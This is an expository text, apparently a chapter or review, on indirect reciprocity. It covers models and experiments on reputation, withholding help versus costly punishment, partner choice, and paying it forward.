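Generous Scoring, a rule for indirect reciprocity, avoids the problem that makes stern judging fail. People who use it judge B only by whether B helped, so a disagreement about C cannot affect anyone's opinion of B. In a very large population with ε = 10%, they forgive 58% of the refusals they see. Nobody can gain by switching to another strategy, even a more complicated one. But the rule has the same weakness as Takahashi's, which is that players are indifferent between helping and refusing.

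Schmid and colleagues also simulated which kind of reciprocity would emerge when players copy successful strategies. Indirect reciprocity did better when players had only a few encounters. When they had many, direct reciprocity produced more cooperation, even if nobody misread anything, because it could more easily start to spread among defectors. A few people who rely on reputation earn little until many others do the same, whereas two people who rely on their own experience can start helping each other at once.

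## Can withholding help take the place of punishment?

If A knows that B refused to help C, A can refuse to help B or punish B. Punishment hurts B more, but A has to give up 1 unit of payoff to inflict it, so a selfish A would rather let somebody else punish B.

### Who will do the punishing?

People do punish in experiments. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* (2007) describes experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players could contribute to a common pool and then pay to fine each other. Contributions fell over the rounds without fines but rose to almost 100% with them, even when players knew they would never meet the same person twice. The punishers lost money, and only other people gained from the offenders' better behaviour.

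It is harder to explain how such a habit could evolve. Suppose everyone contributes to group projects and punishes anyone who doesn't. A newcomer who contributes but never punishes does as well as the others when there is nobody to punish, and saves 1 by not punishing when there is. Leaving punishment to others in this way is called second-order free riding. As such people spread, punishers become too rare to deter defectors, who contribute nothing and eventually displace everyone else. Punishers also have trouble spreading when they are rare, since a few of them among defectors would have to punish nearly everyone they met.

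A group could also punish people who fail to punish defectors. But then its members can save money by punishing defectors and leaving others to punish the non-punishers, so the same problem recurs at the next level. Sigmund adds that experiments have failed to show that people punish at these higher levels.

### Exclusion from mutual aid

Withholding help avoids the second-order free rider problem because A saves 1 by refusing to help B. If observers also accept justified defection, A keeps a good reputation. Panchanathan and Boyd use this to explain contributions to group projects in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004).

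In the model, people live in groups of n. Each member first decides once whether to contribute to a project that benefits the others, at a net loss of K. The group then goes through many rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and every other member can give up c to provide that member with b. Another round follows with probability w.

Defectors neither contribute to the project nor help anyone. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone. "Shunners" (unrelated to the assessment rule called shunning) contribute but try to help only members in good standing. Attempts to help fail with probability e. Members who didn't contribute are in bad standing for life, while contributors who fail to help a deserving neighbour lose their good standing until they next help.

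A lone defector among Shunners saves K but never receives any help. Shunners therefore do better if mutual aid is worth more to them than K:

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > K.

Without mistakes, a member gains (n − 1)(b − c)/n on average from each round of aid, and there are 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The factor 1 − e accounts for failed attempts to help, and 1 − we accounts for the help that members miss while in bad standing after a failure. In a group of ten with b = 3, c = 1, ten rounds on average and a 5% failure rate, the left side is 16.3, so members have reason to contribute to any project that takes less than 16.3 from them.

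Shunners also outperform Cooperators as long as attempts to help sometimes fail. Each failure puts someone in bad standing, and a Cooperator gives up 1 to help that person while a Shunner doesn't. Mistakes therefore favour people who enforce the rule by refusing help. When enforcement means costly punishment, mistakes put the enforcers at a disadvantage, because they lose something each time they punish one. The group still loses from each refusal, since the person refused misses out on 3 and the Shunner saves only 1.

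In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that Panchanathan and Boyd had left out people who contribute to the project but then give no aid, and showed that such people can destroy cooperation in a simplified version of the model. But under the original model's standing rule, they stop receiving aid once they refuse a deserving neighbour. In the example above, they would gain about 2.8 from mutual aid, compared with a Shunner's 16.3.

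Refusing help saves money, but somebody has to find out whom to refuse, and this allows a different kind of free riding that is harder to rule out. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* points out that judging people takes time and effort, so those who skip this work can exploit those who do it. It proposes a remedy from systems in which people pay for punishment in advance, which makes it easy to identify anyone who hasn't paid.

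The model also doesn't explain how people came to link group projects with mutual aid. Suppose most people already help each other but ignore who contributed to the project. A few Shunners arrive and refuse to help non-contributors. The majority see no justification for the refusals, so they consider the Shunners bad and stop helping them. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunners lose. A slight tendency for Shunners to end up in the same groups isn't enough for them to spread.

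Withholding help can take the place of punishment once people link help to contributions. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between contributing to a common pool and helping each other individually, under the same pseudonyms. Players who hadn't contributed received less help in the next round, and contributions stayed high. After round 16, the experimenters told some groups there would be no more rounds of individual help, and contributions in those groups collapsed.

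### How often does costly punishment raise payoffs?

A society that can withhold help might still do better if it also punished. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak tested this in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), using the donation game with public assessment. Donors can help, refuse, or punish by giving up α to make the recipient lose β. An assessment rule labels the donor good or bad for each of these three acts toward a good or a bad recipient, so there are 2⁶ = 64 rules. Ohtsuki and colleagues combined each of them with all nine action rules.

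Cooperation was stable under only two action rules. Donors help good recipients under both, but they refuse to help bad recipients under one and punish them under the other. Refusing is stable only if observers approve of it. Punishing is stable if observers approve of it and condemn donors who merely refuse to help bad recipients. Donors who leave the punishing to others then get a bad reputation and are punished themselves, so even selfish players have a reason to punish.

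Someone with a bad name now loses β as well as missing out on b. If observers misjudge a share μ of cases, withholding is stable if (1 − 2μ)b > c, as before, while punishing is stable if (1 − 2μ)(b + β) exceeds both c and α. Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation with less accurate observers than withholding can. But when everyone follows the rule, only people whom observers have misjudged have a bad name, so each punishment wastes α + β.

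*Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) gives formulas for the average payoffs. The table uses them to show what a player earns on average from one turn as donor and one as recipient when b = 3, c = 1, α = 1 and β = 3.

| Wrong verdicts | Everyone withholds help from the bad | Everyone punishes the bad | Nobody helps or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
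| 10% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 40% | Unstable | −0.4 | 0 |
| 45% | Unstable | Unstable | 0 |

At 40%, the threat of punishment keeps people helping, but they would be better off if nobody helped or punished. With these payoffs, punishing is not the best stable arrangement at any error rate. In an example from Ohtsuki and colleagues, with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2, punishing is best if observers get between 25% and 28.6% of their verdicts wrong. If β rises to 2.5, this range disappears, because harsher punishment also does more harm to people who don't deserve it.

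Murase found that punishment helps under a much wider range of conditions when observers make a different kind of mistake. Suppose they rarely condemn the innocent but often mistake a refusal for help, because people who refuse try to hide it. If observers notice only a quarter of refusals, a refuser loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average under the withholding rule, which is less than the 1 that refusing saves. Under the punishing rule, the expected loss is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so players help. Since hardly anyone gets a bad name by mistake, players almost never have to punish, and they earn nearly as much as if withholding had worked.

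Kim and Murase reach a similar result when donors and observers sometimes don't know a recipient's reputation. Cooperative donors help such recipients, so a wrongdoer loses help only when someone recognises them. Costly punishment is a heavier penalty, which compensates for the chance of escaping it. It is most useful when people often overlook offences but rarely condemn the innocent.

### What people do when they can punish

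Ohtsuki and colleagues predicted that costly punishment would be inefficient in most experiments where people could build reputations over many rounds and choose between helping, refusing and punishing. In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers*, Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) ran such an experiment with 140 people in 14 groups of ten. In each of 100 rounds, a computer randomly paired anonymous donors and recipients. Each donor saw the recipient's last three choices as a donor. For a small fee, the donor could also see what the recipient had known about the people they had helped or refused.

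Donors could spend 200 francs, the experiment's currency, to give the recipient 250, or pass at no cost. They could also pay 50 francs to "hurt" the recipient. This took 250 francs from the recipient in eight groups but was symbolic in the other six.

Harmful punishment did not make people more generous. Donors helped 61.2% of the time where it was available and 60.0% where punishment was only symbolic. Harmful punishment was also rare, at 3.4% of choices compared with 1.1% for symbolic punishment. But it changed which strategies earned the most. The table shows average payoffs in francs over the first 90 rounds. "Image" strategies use image scoring, while "standing" strategies excuse justified refusals.

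| Strategy | Symbolic punishment | Harmful punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 23.69 | 6.16 |
| Help only to repair one's own record | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| Reward helpers, by image | 14.27 | 14.80 |
| Reward helpers, by standing | 11.29 | 13.80 |
| Always help | 4.79 | 7.51 |
| Reward helpers and hurt others, by standing | Nobody | 6.36 |
| Reward helpers and hurt others, by image | Nobody | −5.39 |

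In the groups where punishment was harmful, donors used it 12.8% of the time against people who always passed, which was enough to remove those people's advantage. This is evidence against relying on withheld help alone, but there are two reasons for caution. The averages depend on very few people, since only five always passed in the groups with symbolic punishment and eight in the others. The experiment also offered little reward for a good reputation, since recipients gained only 1.25 times what donors gave up. At that ratio, withholding help is stable in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model only if observers get fewer than 10% of their judgments wrong.

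The experiment didn't solve the second-order problem either. Punishers earned much less than people who rewarded helpers and left the punishing to others. If players gradually copied the most successful strategies, punishers would become rarer, and always passing could become profitable again.

The economist Bettina Rockenbach and the biologist Manfred Milinski let people choose whether to allow punishment. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes how they divided students into groups of eight for 20 rounds of contributing to a common pool. Before each round, players chose between a group where they could build a reputation and one where they could also pay to punish. In a separate experiment, players chose between a group with only punishment and one with neither punishment nor reputation building.

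In both experiments, 70% of players at first chose the group without punishment. When reputation was available in both groups, more and more of them later moved to the group that also had punishment. Contributions were highest there. Reputation replaced most of the punishment in that group, as players spent about two thirds less on it than where it was the only way to discipline people. They punished free riders less often but more severely.

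In a simulation by Ohtsuki and colleagues, players instead moved quickly to whichever group had the higher payoff, usually the one that only withheld help. The researchers caution that their simulation and the experiment aren't directly comparable. In the experiment, players punished people for not contributing to a common pool, and there was a single round of individual help after each contribution. The punishing rule in the simulation also requires observers to think worse of donors who only refuse help than of those who punish. Milinski reports that people gain reputation by rewarding others, but even justified punishment leaves a punisher's reputation unchanged.

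### Harm that benefits the person who inflicts it

People can punish someone without sacrificing anything themselves. On the small Fijian island of Yasawa, villagers reliably turn up for communal work, but in experiments they generally won't pay to punish others. When someone persistently fails to contribute, gossip damages that person's reputation, and people with old grudges may steal the offender's crops. The community normally investigates thefts, but it ignores those from people with bad reputations. Researchers call this negative indirect reciprocity.

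Suppose that chances to steal and calls to contribute come equally often, that a theft gives the thief 1 and takes 3 from the victim, and that a contribution takes 1 from the contributor. People get a bad name by stealing from someone with a good one, and regain a good name by contributing. Someone who robs everybody and never contributes gains 1 from stealing and saves 1 by not contributing, but becomes a permanent target and loses 3. If mistakes are rare, following the rule is better whenever the victim's loss exceeds the thief's gain plus the contributor's loss, as it does here.

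A villager who robs an offender benefits from it, so there is no second-order problem, just as there is none with refusing help. But robbery punishes the offender, because it takes away something they already had. Each theft also destroys 2 units of value. Observers can notice a theft more easily than a failure to help, so robbery requires less of them.

The evidence from outside Yasawa is mixed. In the Colombian communities described in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, people took more from those they themselves considered selfish, but a general reputation for selfishness mostly didn't make someone a target. This pattern looks more like a personal response than a community sanction.

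### Choosing a better partner

People who behave badly can also lose future partners, even if nobody wants to penalise them. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) distinguish this reputation-based partner choice from indirect reciprocity. An observer who rewards a helper through indirect reciprocity gives something up. With partner choice, people see who helps others and then choose whom to work with, and two helpful people who choose each other both benefit.

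Suppose A can form a lasting partnership with only one person. A earns 2 a round with a partner who always helps in return, but loses 1 a round by helping someone who never does. A therefore avoids the unhelpful person out of self-interest, provided past conduct predicts future conduct. This choice benefits A even if it doesn't earn A a good reputation, so observers don't have to recognise justified defection.

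Partner choice can discipline people as effectively as withheld help, but it doesn't require them to have broken a rule. When everyone competes for the best partners, a person's prospects depend on how much they help compared with others. A fairly generous person can be left without a partner because a neighbour is more generous. Roberts and colleagues call the resulting escalation in generosity "competitive helping". People who avoid a wrongdoer may therefore be enforcing a norm or just looking for a better partner, and the wrongdoer's losses don't show which.

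### Does morality depend on punishment?

In *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems* (2005), the philosopher Chandra Sripada argues that reciprocity, defined as answering like with like, as in Tit For Tat, cannot explain why people obey moral rules. The argument has three parts.

Reciprocity works badly in large groups because it can't single out the offender, as punishment can. If ten people share a project and one stops contributing, the other nine can respond only by stopping too, which hurts everyone.

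Many rules also have nothing to do with exchanging favours. A person cannot deter a neighbour from beating his child by beating their own, or uphold a ban on incest by threatening to commit it. But punishment can enforce any rule if it is severe enough.

Communities don't behave as reciprocity predicts. When someone takes too much water from a shared watering hole, the others criticise the offender, deny them water, expel them from the group or hit them, rather than taking too much themselves.

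The first two objections don't apply to Panchanathan and Boyd's model. Shunners keep contributing to the project and refuse aid only to the offender, so the refusal is as selective as a fine. The offence also doesn't have to resemble the response. Their condition for stability doesn't include the project's benefit, so the threat of losing mutual aid can uphold any rule, as long as breaking it is worth less to people than the aid they would lose. The threat could deter a parent from beating a child or support a pointless food taboo. Sripada regards the ability to explain harmful and widely differing norms as an advantage of punishment, but withholding help can explain them too.

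The watering hole is harder to classify. Sripada counts exclusion and loss of reputation as punishment, and even a raised eyebrow if it conveys blame. By that definition, much of the evidence for punishment is also evidence for indirect reciprocity. Sripada acknowledges that exclusion resembles reciprocity because it works partly by withholding benefits, and that the boundary between the two isn't sharp.

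The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about why people would sanction offenders. Sripada holds that punishing is nearly always a burden on the punisher, even when it takes the form of criticism, because critics spend time watching others and risk a backlash. He thinks people accept this burden partly because they treat punishing as a duty and blame those who neglect it. On Panchanathan and Boyd's account, people need no such motive to refuse to help an offender, although somebody still has to watch how others behave.

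Withholding help is also a more limited penalty than fines or violence, because it can take no more from people than the help they would otherwise have received. In the group of ten above, a member who stands to gain 20 by breaking a rule will break it, since they would lose only 16.3 by being excluded. Exclusion also won't deter anyone rich or self-sufficient enough to do without their neighbours. Hitting the offender at the watering hole, or taking their property, can deter people whom exclusion would not, but then someone must again be willing to bear the burden of punishing.

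## Do people reward past conduct, or help in order to be helped later?

The threat of losing help deters people only if others act on what they know about a wrongdoer and the wrongdoer expects them to. Researchers test both conditions with a laboratory version of the donation game, usually called the helping game. A computer repeatedly pairs participants as donor and recipient. Before deciding whether to help, the donor sees how the recipient behaved as a donor in earlier rounds. Participants are anonymous and change partners every round, so the donor has little reason to expect the same person to return the favour.

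Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski published the first such experiment in 2000. As Milinski describes it, 80 Swiss students played six rounds in groups of ten. In each round, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. Donors could pay 2 Swiss francs to give the recipient 4, and they saw all of the recipient's earlier choices under a pseudonym. Recipients who got help had better records, on average, than those who didn't. Even donors who seldom helped were more likely to do so when the recipient had a good record.

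Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram (2006) ran a much longer version, with at least 90 rounds, in which donors saw the recipient's last six choices. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) reports that these donors helped far more often than donors in a version without records, and that they favoured recipients who had helped more.

Neither experiment shows why donors did this, because every gift to a recipient with a good record also improved the donor's own record. Many of Seinen and Schram's donors considered their own records when deciding. Removing the records doesn't separate the two motives either, because donors then can't see how recipients behaved or build a reputation. The preference for recipients with good records could also be self-interested. A donor who wants a fairly good record can still refuse occasionally, and may as well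 refuse someone with a bad record.

### Hiding half of the records

One solution is to let people respond once and then end the experiment, as Kahneman and colleagues did in 1986. Charness and colleagues describe that study as perhaps the earliest on indirect reciprocity. Participants first chose between splitting $20 evenly with a stranger and keeping $18. Some of them then learned that one person had split the money evenly and another had kept $18. They could take $6 and give $6 to the selfish person, or take $5 and give $5 to the fair one. Many gave up the extra dollar, although they had no reputation to gain. But this choice both rewards one person and penalises the other, and the design cannot show how much more people would do if others were watching.

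Engelmann and Fischbacher measured both motives in one experiment. Eighty students in Zurich, in five sessions of 16, played 80 rounds. Donors could give up 6 points to give the recipient 15. Each player had a score showing how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Half of the players had a public score for the first 40 rounds and a private one for the last 40, and the other half had the reverse. Everyone knew this from the start.

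Players whose own scores were private could still see other players' public scores. Engelmann and Fischbacher compare them to visitors who stay in a small town long enough to hear the gossip but leave before anyone can gossip about them. If these players favour recipients with good scores, they cannot be doing so to build a reputation. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Donor's own score | Recipient's score is public | Recipient's score is private |
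|---|---|---|
| Public | 74% | 69% |
| Private | 37% | 32% |

Having a public score doubled the helping rate, whether or not the donor could see the recipient's score. This is strong evidence of strategic reputation building. The response to past conduct appears only when recipients are separated by score, because in the averages more help for good recipients is offset by less help for bad ones. Engelmann and Fischbacher estimated by regression that a typical donor with a private score had about a 4% chance of helping someone who had helped once in five turns, but a 57% chance of helping someone who had helped every time. For donors with a public score, the chance rose from 44% to 86%. They discriminated somewhat less because they also helped many people with bad scores, which makes sense if refusing anyone lowers one's own score.

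Neither motive explains why donors helped 32% of the time when both scores were private. These donors knew nothing about the recipient and could not build a reputation, so they may have cared about others or wanted to raise the group's total earnings.

Engelmann and Fischbacher considered other reasons why donors with private scores might favour good recipients. A preference for helping the poor seems unlikely to explain it, because players with higher public scores earned more, at least up to a score of 4. Donors might instead hope that a grateful recipient would be more generous in later rounds. That motive should weaken as the end of the game approaches, but helping declined only in the last two rounds, and mainly among players with public scores.

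### The players who did best

Helping often, but not every time, was the most profitable policy. A public score of 4 was worth 2.42 points a round after subtracting what players gave up as donors, compared with 1.92 for a perfect 5 and 1.39 for a 3. Players seem to have noticed this, since the most common public score was 4, and players with public scores helped more when they were below it and less when they were above it. The most common private score was 0.

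Because everyone played under both conditions, Engelmann and Fischbacher could also classify individuals. Of the 80 players, 43 helped at least twice as often when their score was public as when it was private, and 20 of these never helped when it was private. By a separate test, 39 players clearly favoured recipients with good scores. Twenty players were in both groups, managing their own reputations and also rewarding others for theirs.

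Players who managed their own reputations but ignored other people's earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Players who rewarded good scores and reacted little to being seen earned only 0.69 times the average. If people copied whoever earned most, those who reward good scores would become rarer, and a good score would be worth less. Eventually even the reputation builders would have no reason to help. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that players who help only when seen, whatever the recipient's record, could invade a population of Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators, and about 15% of the participants in Zurich behaved this way.

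The experiment doesn't show that indirect reciprocity must die out, for two reasons. Players who helped in private could get nothing back because the experiment hid what they did, so part of their loss comes from the design. Scores also didn't show whom a player had refused, so a player who refused only bad recipients looked no better than one who refused at random. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that players who reward good conduct might survive if observers could tell the difference, as they can under Sugden's standing.

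### Being trusted for having trusted others

Charness and colleagues tested whether people would build a reputation through an act that seldom benefits them directly. In their game, the first player can keep 35 points, which leaves the second player with nothing, or trust the second player with 100. The second player then either keeps all 100 or returns 45. The researchers divided 160 students in Shanghai into groups of ten, which played 36 rounds with changing partners and roles.

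| What first players could look up | How often they trusted | How often second players returned 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 24% |
| Whether the second player had returned points to others | 54% | 66% |
| Whether the second player had trusted others | 54% | 28% |

In the second row, trusting someone with a good record is mostly self-interest, since that person will probably return the points. The third row is closer to a helping game, because first players who trusted got back only 13 points on average, for a net loss of about 22, while their partners gained about 87. Even so, they trusted as often as the first players in the second row.

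First players who checked the record also used it to choose whom to trust. They trusted the second player 78% of the time if that person had trusted others more than 90% of the time, but only 23% of the time if that rate was 40% or lower. People who trusted more often therefore received more trust and tended to earn more overall, although this link was no longer significant once Charness and colleagues adjusted for differences between groups.

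First players may have believed that trusting people are also more likely to return points. This was true in the first half of the experiment but not in the second, yet first players continued to favour people who had trusted others. Charness and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity largely explained these choices by then. However, every first player's choice went on their own record, so this experiment is no better than Seinen and Schram's at separating a reward for past trust from an investment in being trusted later.

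### A reward from an uninvolved person

The two motives are easier to separate if one person can only reward and another can only hope for a reward. Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, used this arrangement with 96 people in Bonn. An investor could send up to 60 of 100 points to a trustee, who received triple the amount sent. The trustee could return nothing, or one, two or three times what the investor had sent. In a second stage, an investor from another pair could give up some points to reward the trustee, who again received triple the amount. Participants knew about the second stage from the start in half of the sessions and learned about it only after the first stage in the others.

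The people who could give rewards had nothing to gain by it, because they played only once and nobody could respond. Still, 33 of the 44 gave something in at least some cases, and they gave more to trustees who had returned more. A trustee who left both sides with equal earnings received about as much as someone who had never had a choice, and generally had to return everything to receive more.

Trustees returned significantly more when they knew a reward was possible. Three of 22 never returned anything, compared with nine of 22 when they didn't know. Investors did not anticipate the higher returns, or at least did not send more in expectation of them.

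People may be less grateful for generosity that could have been calculated. In a 2009 experiment, Stanca and colleagues found that people gave smaller rewards when the recipient had known in advance that a reward was possible. Zhurakhovska did not find this effect, but she cautions that the people giving rewards had just been investors themselves, so they may have cared more about how much money investors got back than about why it was returned.

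### Do observers excuse a justified refusal?

In most of these experiments, the records showed only whether someone had helped. If donors can also find out whom a person refused, they can excuse justified refusals. Milinski and colleagues gave participants this information in 2001. Participants took much longer to decide, but Charness and colleagues note that their choices did not reveal how they used the information. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) provided less information, covering only one earlier round, and found that people used it much as Sugden's standing requires.

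In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) let donors request information about recipients' past choices, which shows what donors want to know. They ran 100 rounds with 160 people in groups of ten. After seeing the recipient's last three choices, donors could give up 200 points so that the recipient received 250. In 12 of the 16 groups, donors could also pick one of these three choices and see what the recipient had known about the other person when deciding whether to help. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

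Donors mostly asked about refusals, which made up 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when donors had to pay for it. They asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, perhaps to break a tie.

The answers affected whether donors helped. Swakman and colleagues estimate that when a recipient had refused to help someone, the odds that the donor would help the recipient were about 16 times higher if the person refused had never helped in the three choices shown than if that person had always helped. Donors also preferred recipients who had helped good people to those who had helped bad people, as stern judging requires, but this changed the odds only about threefold.

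Donors differed a great deal. The largest group looked only at whether the recipient had helped. They helped 4% of recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority consistently used the extra information, and all but one of them used it to excuse justified refusals. Anyone who refuses a person with a bad reputation therefore keeps a good reputation with some observers and loses it with others, and this kind of disagreement causes problems in models of private assessment. The extra information also did little to increase cooperation. Donors helped 60% of the time when it was free, 51% when they had to pay for it and 48% when it was unavailable, and these differences were not statistically significant.

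Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked three groups of 200 people in Japan to rate a person who agreed or refused to help someone. One group read about a restaurant worker asking a colleague to take over a night shift, another about someone asking a neighbour for advice, and the third about a helping game. The person asking was either helpful and well liked or selfish and disliked. The table gives the median ratings, on a scale from 3 to 15 with 9 as the midpoint.

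| Conduct | Night shift | Advice | Helping game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Most participants rated refusing to help a bad person near the middle of the scale, with a median of 9, so they seem to have withheld judgment rather than split between approval and disapproval. They also thought well of those who helped a bad person, contrary to stern judging.

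This pattern resembles L1 of the leading eight, under which refusing to help a bad person leaves the refuser's reputation unchanged. If people judge this way, someone can safely refuse a bad person without being praised for it, because observers ignore the refusal. This could also explain why donors in Swakman and colleagues' study helped people who had refused defectors, since ignoring those refusals leaves the rest of their record intact. However, Yamamoto and colleagues' participants rated imaginary people and gave up nothing by doing so. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a neutral rating meant "I don't know" or "it doesn't matter".

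### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) tested for indirect reciprocity on a website where members provide each other with free services. They created new profiles that differed only in whether the owner had provided the service to others, then used them to send requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to agree if the person asking had served others. This shows that people use such records when deciding whether to provide a real service, but not why. Members may have agreed because doing so added to their own records, or because a stranger who had served others seemed safer to deal with.

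Yoeli and colleagues (2013) worked with an electricity company to vary whether neighbours could see which residents had signed up for a programme to prevent blackouts. As in Zurich, being seen made a large difference. Among 2,413 people, it tripled participation, and its effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment. But nobody measured whether neighbours later treated participants better, so residents may have been avoiding embarrassment rather than expecting help in return.

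### Help for someone who has done nothing

Paying it forward, where A helps B because C helped A, doesn't reward B's past conduct. If nobody else finds out, A doesn't gain a reputation either. Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay it forward*, mention a Dairy Queen in Minnesota where customers kept paying for the next car in line until the chain was 900 cars long.

Greiner and Levati (2005) studied this in closed rings of three or six people, where each amount sent tripled on its way to the next person. Players sent more if they had received more, and they sent more in rings of three than in rings of six. This fits Boyd and Richerson's finding that cooperation is harder to sustain in long rings. In a ring, though, help may come back to the person who gave it, so players had a selfish reason to pass it on.

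Mujcic and Leibbrandt (2018) also studied paying it forward in a field experiment. But receiving a gift makes people richer, and richer people may give more wherever their money came from. Chuan and Zhang argue that this study and many others cannot rule out this explanation, so they compared people who had the same amount of money but had obtained it in different ways.

The experiment used three games with chips worth $1 each. For each chip a player gave, the recipient gained two. In the control game, C started with 2 chips, A with 3 and B with none, and the only decision was whether A would give a chip to B. In the other two games, C started with 3 chips and A with 1, and C could give a chip to A. That left C with 2 chips and A with 3, as in the control game, and A then decided whether to give a chip to B. One of these games let A give to B only if C had given to A, while the other let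 A give either way.

Chuan and Zhang also built a model in which A might give for three psychological reasons:

- Altruism. A values each chip that someone else gains at a. B gains 2 chips, so this is worth 2a.
- Inequity aversion. A dislikes having more than others. If A keeps the chip, A is ahead of C by 1 and of B by 3, or by 2 on average. Giving makes everyone equal, which is worth 2β, where β measures the strength of this dislike.
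- Reciprocity. If C was kind to A, A wants to be kind to B. This is worth z(2 − e), where z is the strength of the motive and e is the probability with which A thinks C expected A to give.

The last term is smaller when e is higher because C's gift then looks less kind. If C expected A to pass a chip on, C was not really intending A to end up with 3. Giving takes 1 chip from A, so after a gift from C, A should give if

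2a + 2β + z(2 − e) > 1.

In the control game, C had no chance to be kind, so the reciprocity term drops out. With a = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the left side is 0.8, so A keeps the chip. If z is 0.3, a gift from C raises the left side to at least 1.1, so A gives.

In the experiment, 403 people recruited online said what they would do in every position, then were paid for one randomly assigned game and role. They couldn't see or contact each other, so they couldn't earn a reputation by giving.

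| A's situation | Share of people who gave to B |
|---|---|
| A started with 3 chips | 44.7% |
| A has 3 chips because C gave, and could not have given otherwise | 53.1% |
| A has 3 chips because C gave, but could have given anyway | 54.1% |
| A has 1 chip because C gave nothing | 23.3% |

A has the same number of chips and faces the same choice in the first three rows, so the difference of 8 to 9 percentage points between the first row and the next two is the effect of kindness alone. The low rate in the last row is harder to interpret. A may be responding to C's unkindness, but A also has just one chip and would have none left after giving. Nearly a quarter still gave, which points to altruism, because neither of the other motives in the model would lead A to give.

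People were slightly less likely to start a chain when their gift could travel further. About 40% gave in C's position, compared with 44.7% in A's position in the control game, where the chain ends with B. If people enjoyed the thought of their gift travelling further, C should have given more often than A. Chuan and Zhang attribute C's lower rate to inequity aversion. A can make everyone equal by giving, but C may end up with 2 chips while A keeps 3.

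The full version of the model was consistent with the choices of 89% of people. That figure was 88% without inequity aversion, 70% without reciprocity and only 31% without altruism. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the full model fits, because it allows any choice in some of the comparisons, so no choice in those comparisons can contradict it. The ranking of altruism above reciprocity and the small size of the kindness effect are more informative.

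An effect of this size could not make paying it forward profitable. Suppose four people form a ring and C decides whether to help A. In the table, being helped rather than refused raises the chance that A helps the next person by about 31 percentage points, including the part that comes from A having more chips. If every later link responds in the same way, C's help raises the chance that the last person helps C by 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31, or 3 percentage points. With b = 3 and c = 1, C gives up 1 for an expected return of 0.09.

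## Do people care about the third party, or read a sign of how they would be treated?

In Engelmann and Fischbacher's Zurich helping game, people favoured recipients with good records even when helping could not build their own reputation. They must have had another reason to care how recipients had treated others.

Suppose A sees B drive past a stranded stranger, and an hour later finds B beside the road with a flat tyre. A may drive on because B refused to help a stranger who deserved it, or because the refusal suggests that B would have driven past A too. B gets no help in either case, but only the first reason involves concern for the stranger.

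### Writing the motives down

Let u_A, u_B and u_C be what the three people earn. The simplest way to make A care about C is to let A maximise u_A + αu_C, where α is the value A puts on each unit that C earns. This gives A a reason to help C, but no reason to reward or refuse B. B has already helped or refused C, and in a one-off encounter nothing A does to B will change that. Concern for C can affect B only if it changes how much A values B's payoff. One way to write this is

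U_A = u_A + αu_C + (a + αk)u_B,

where a is A's regard for people in general, and k is 1 if B helped C and −1 if B refused. Helping B takes 1 from A and gives B 3, so A helps if the weight on B's payoff is above 1/3. If a and α are both 0.2, the weight is 0.4 when B helped C and 0 when B refused, so A helps only a B who helped C.

The economist David Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, makes A's regard for B depend on what sort of person A takes B to be. Everyone has a hidden coefficient between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruistic people, zero for selfish people and negative for spiteful people. The weight A puts on B's payoff is

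(a_A + λa_B)/(1 + λ),

where a_A and a_B are their coefficients. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and if it is above 0, A cares more about people who care about others. A can't see a_B and has to infer it from what B does, including what B does to C.

To see how this produces indirect reciprocity, suppose λ is 0.5 and the population is split equally among people with coefficients of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. B knows nothing about C, so B assumes that C has the average coefficient, 0.3. B then cares enough to help C only if B's own coefficient is 0.6. If B helps, A concludes that B's coefficient is 0.6. If B refuses, it is 0 or 0.3, so A's best guess is 0.15. The table shows how much A values B's gain of 3 from A's help. A helps if this value is more than 1.

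| A's coefficient | A knows nothing about B | B helped C | B refused C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.35 |

Selfish people help nobody and the kindest help everybody. People with a coefficient of 0.3 are discriminators but, unlike Nowak and Sigmund's, they refuse to help strangers without a record. None of them cares about C once C's encounter with B is over.

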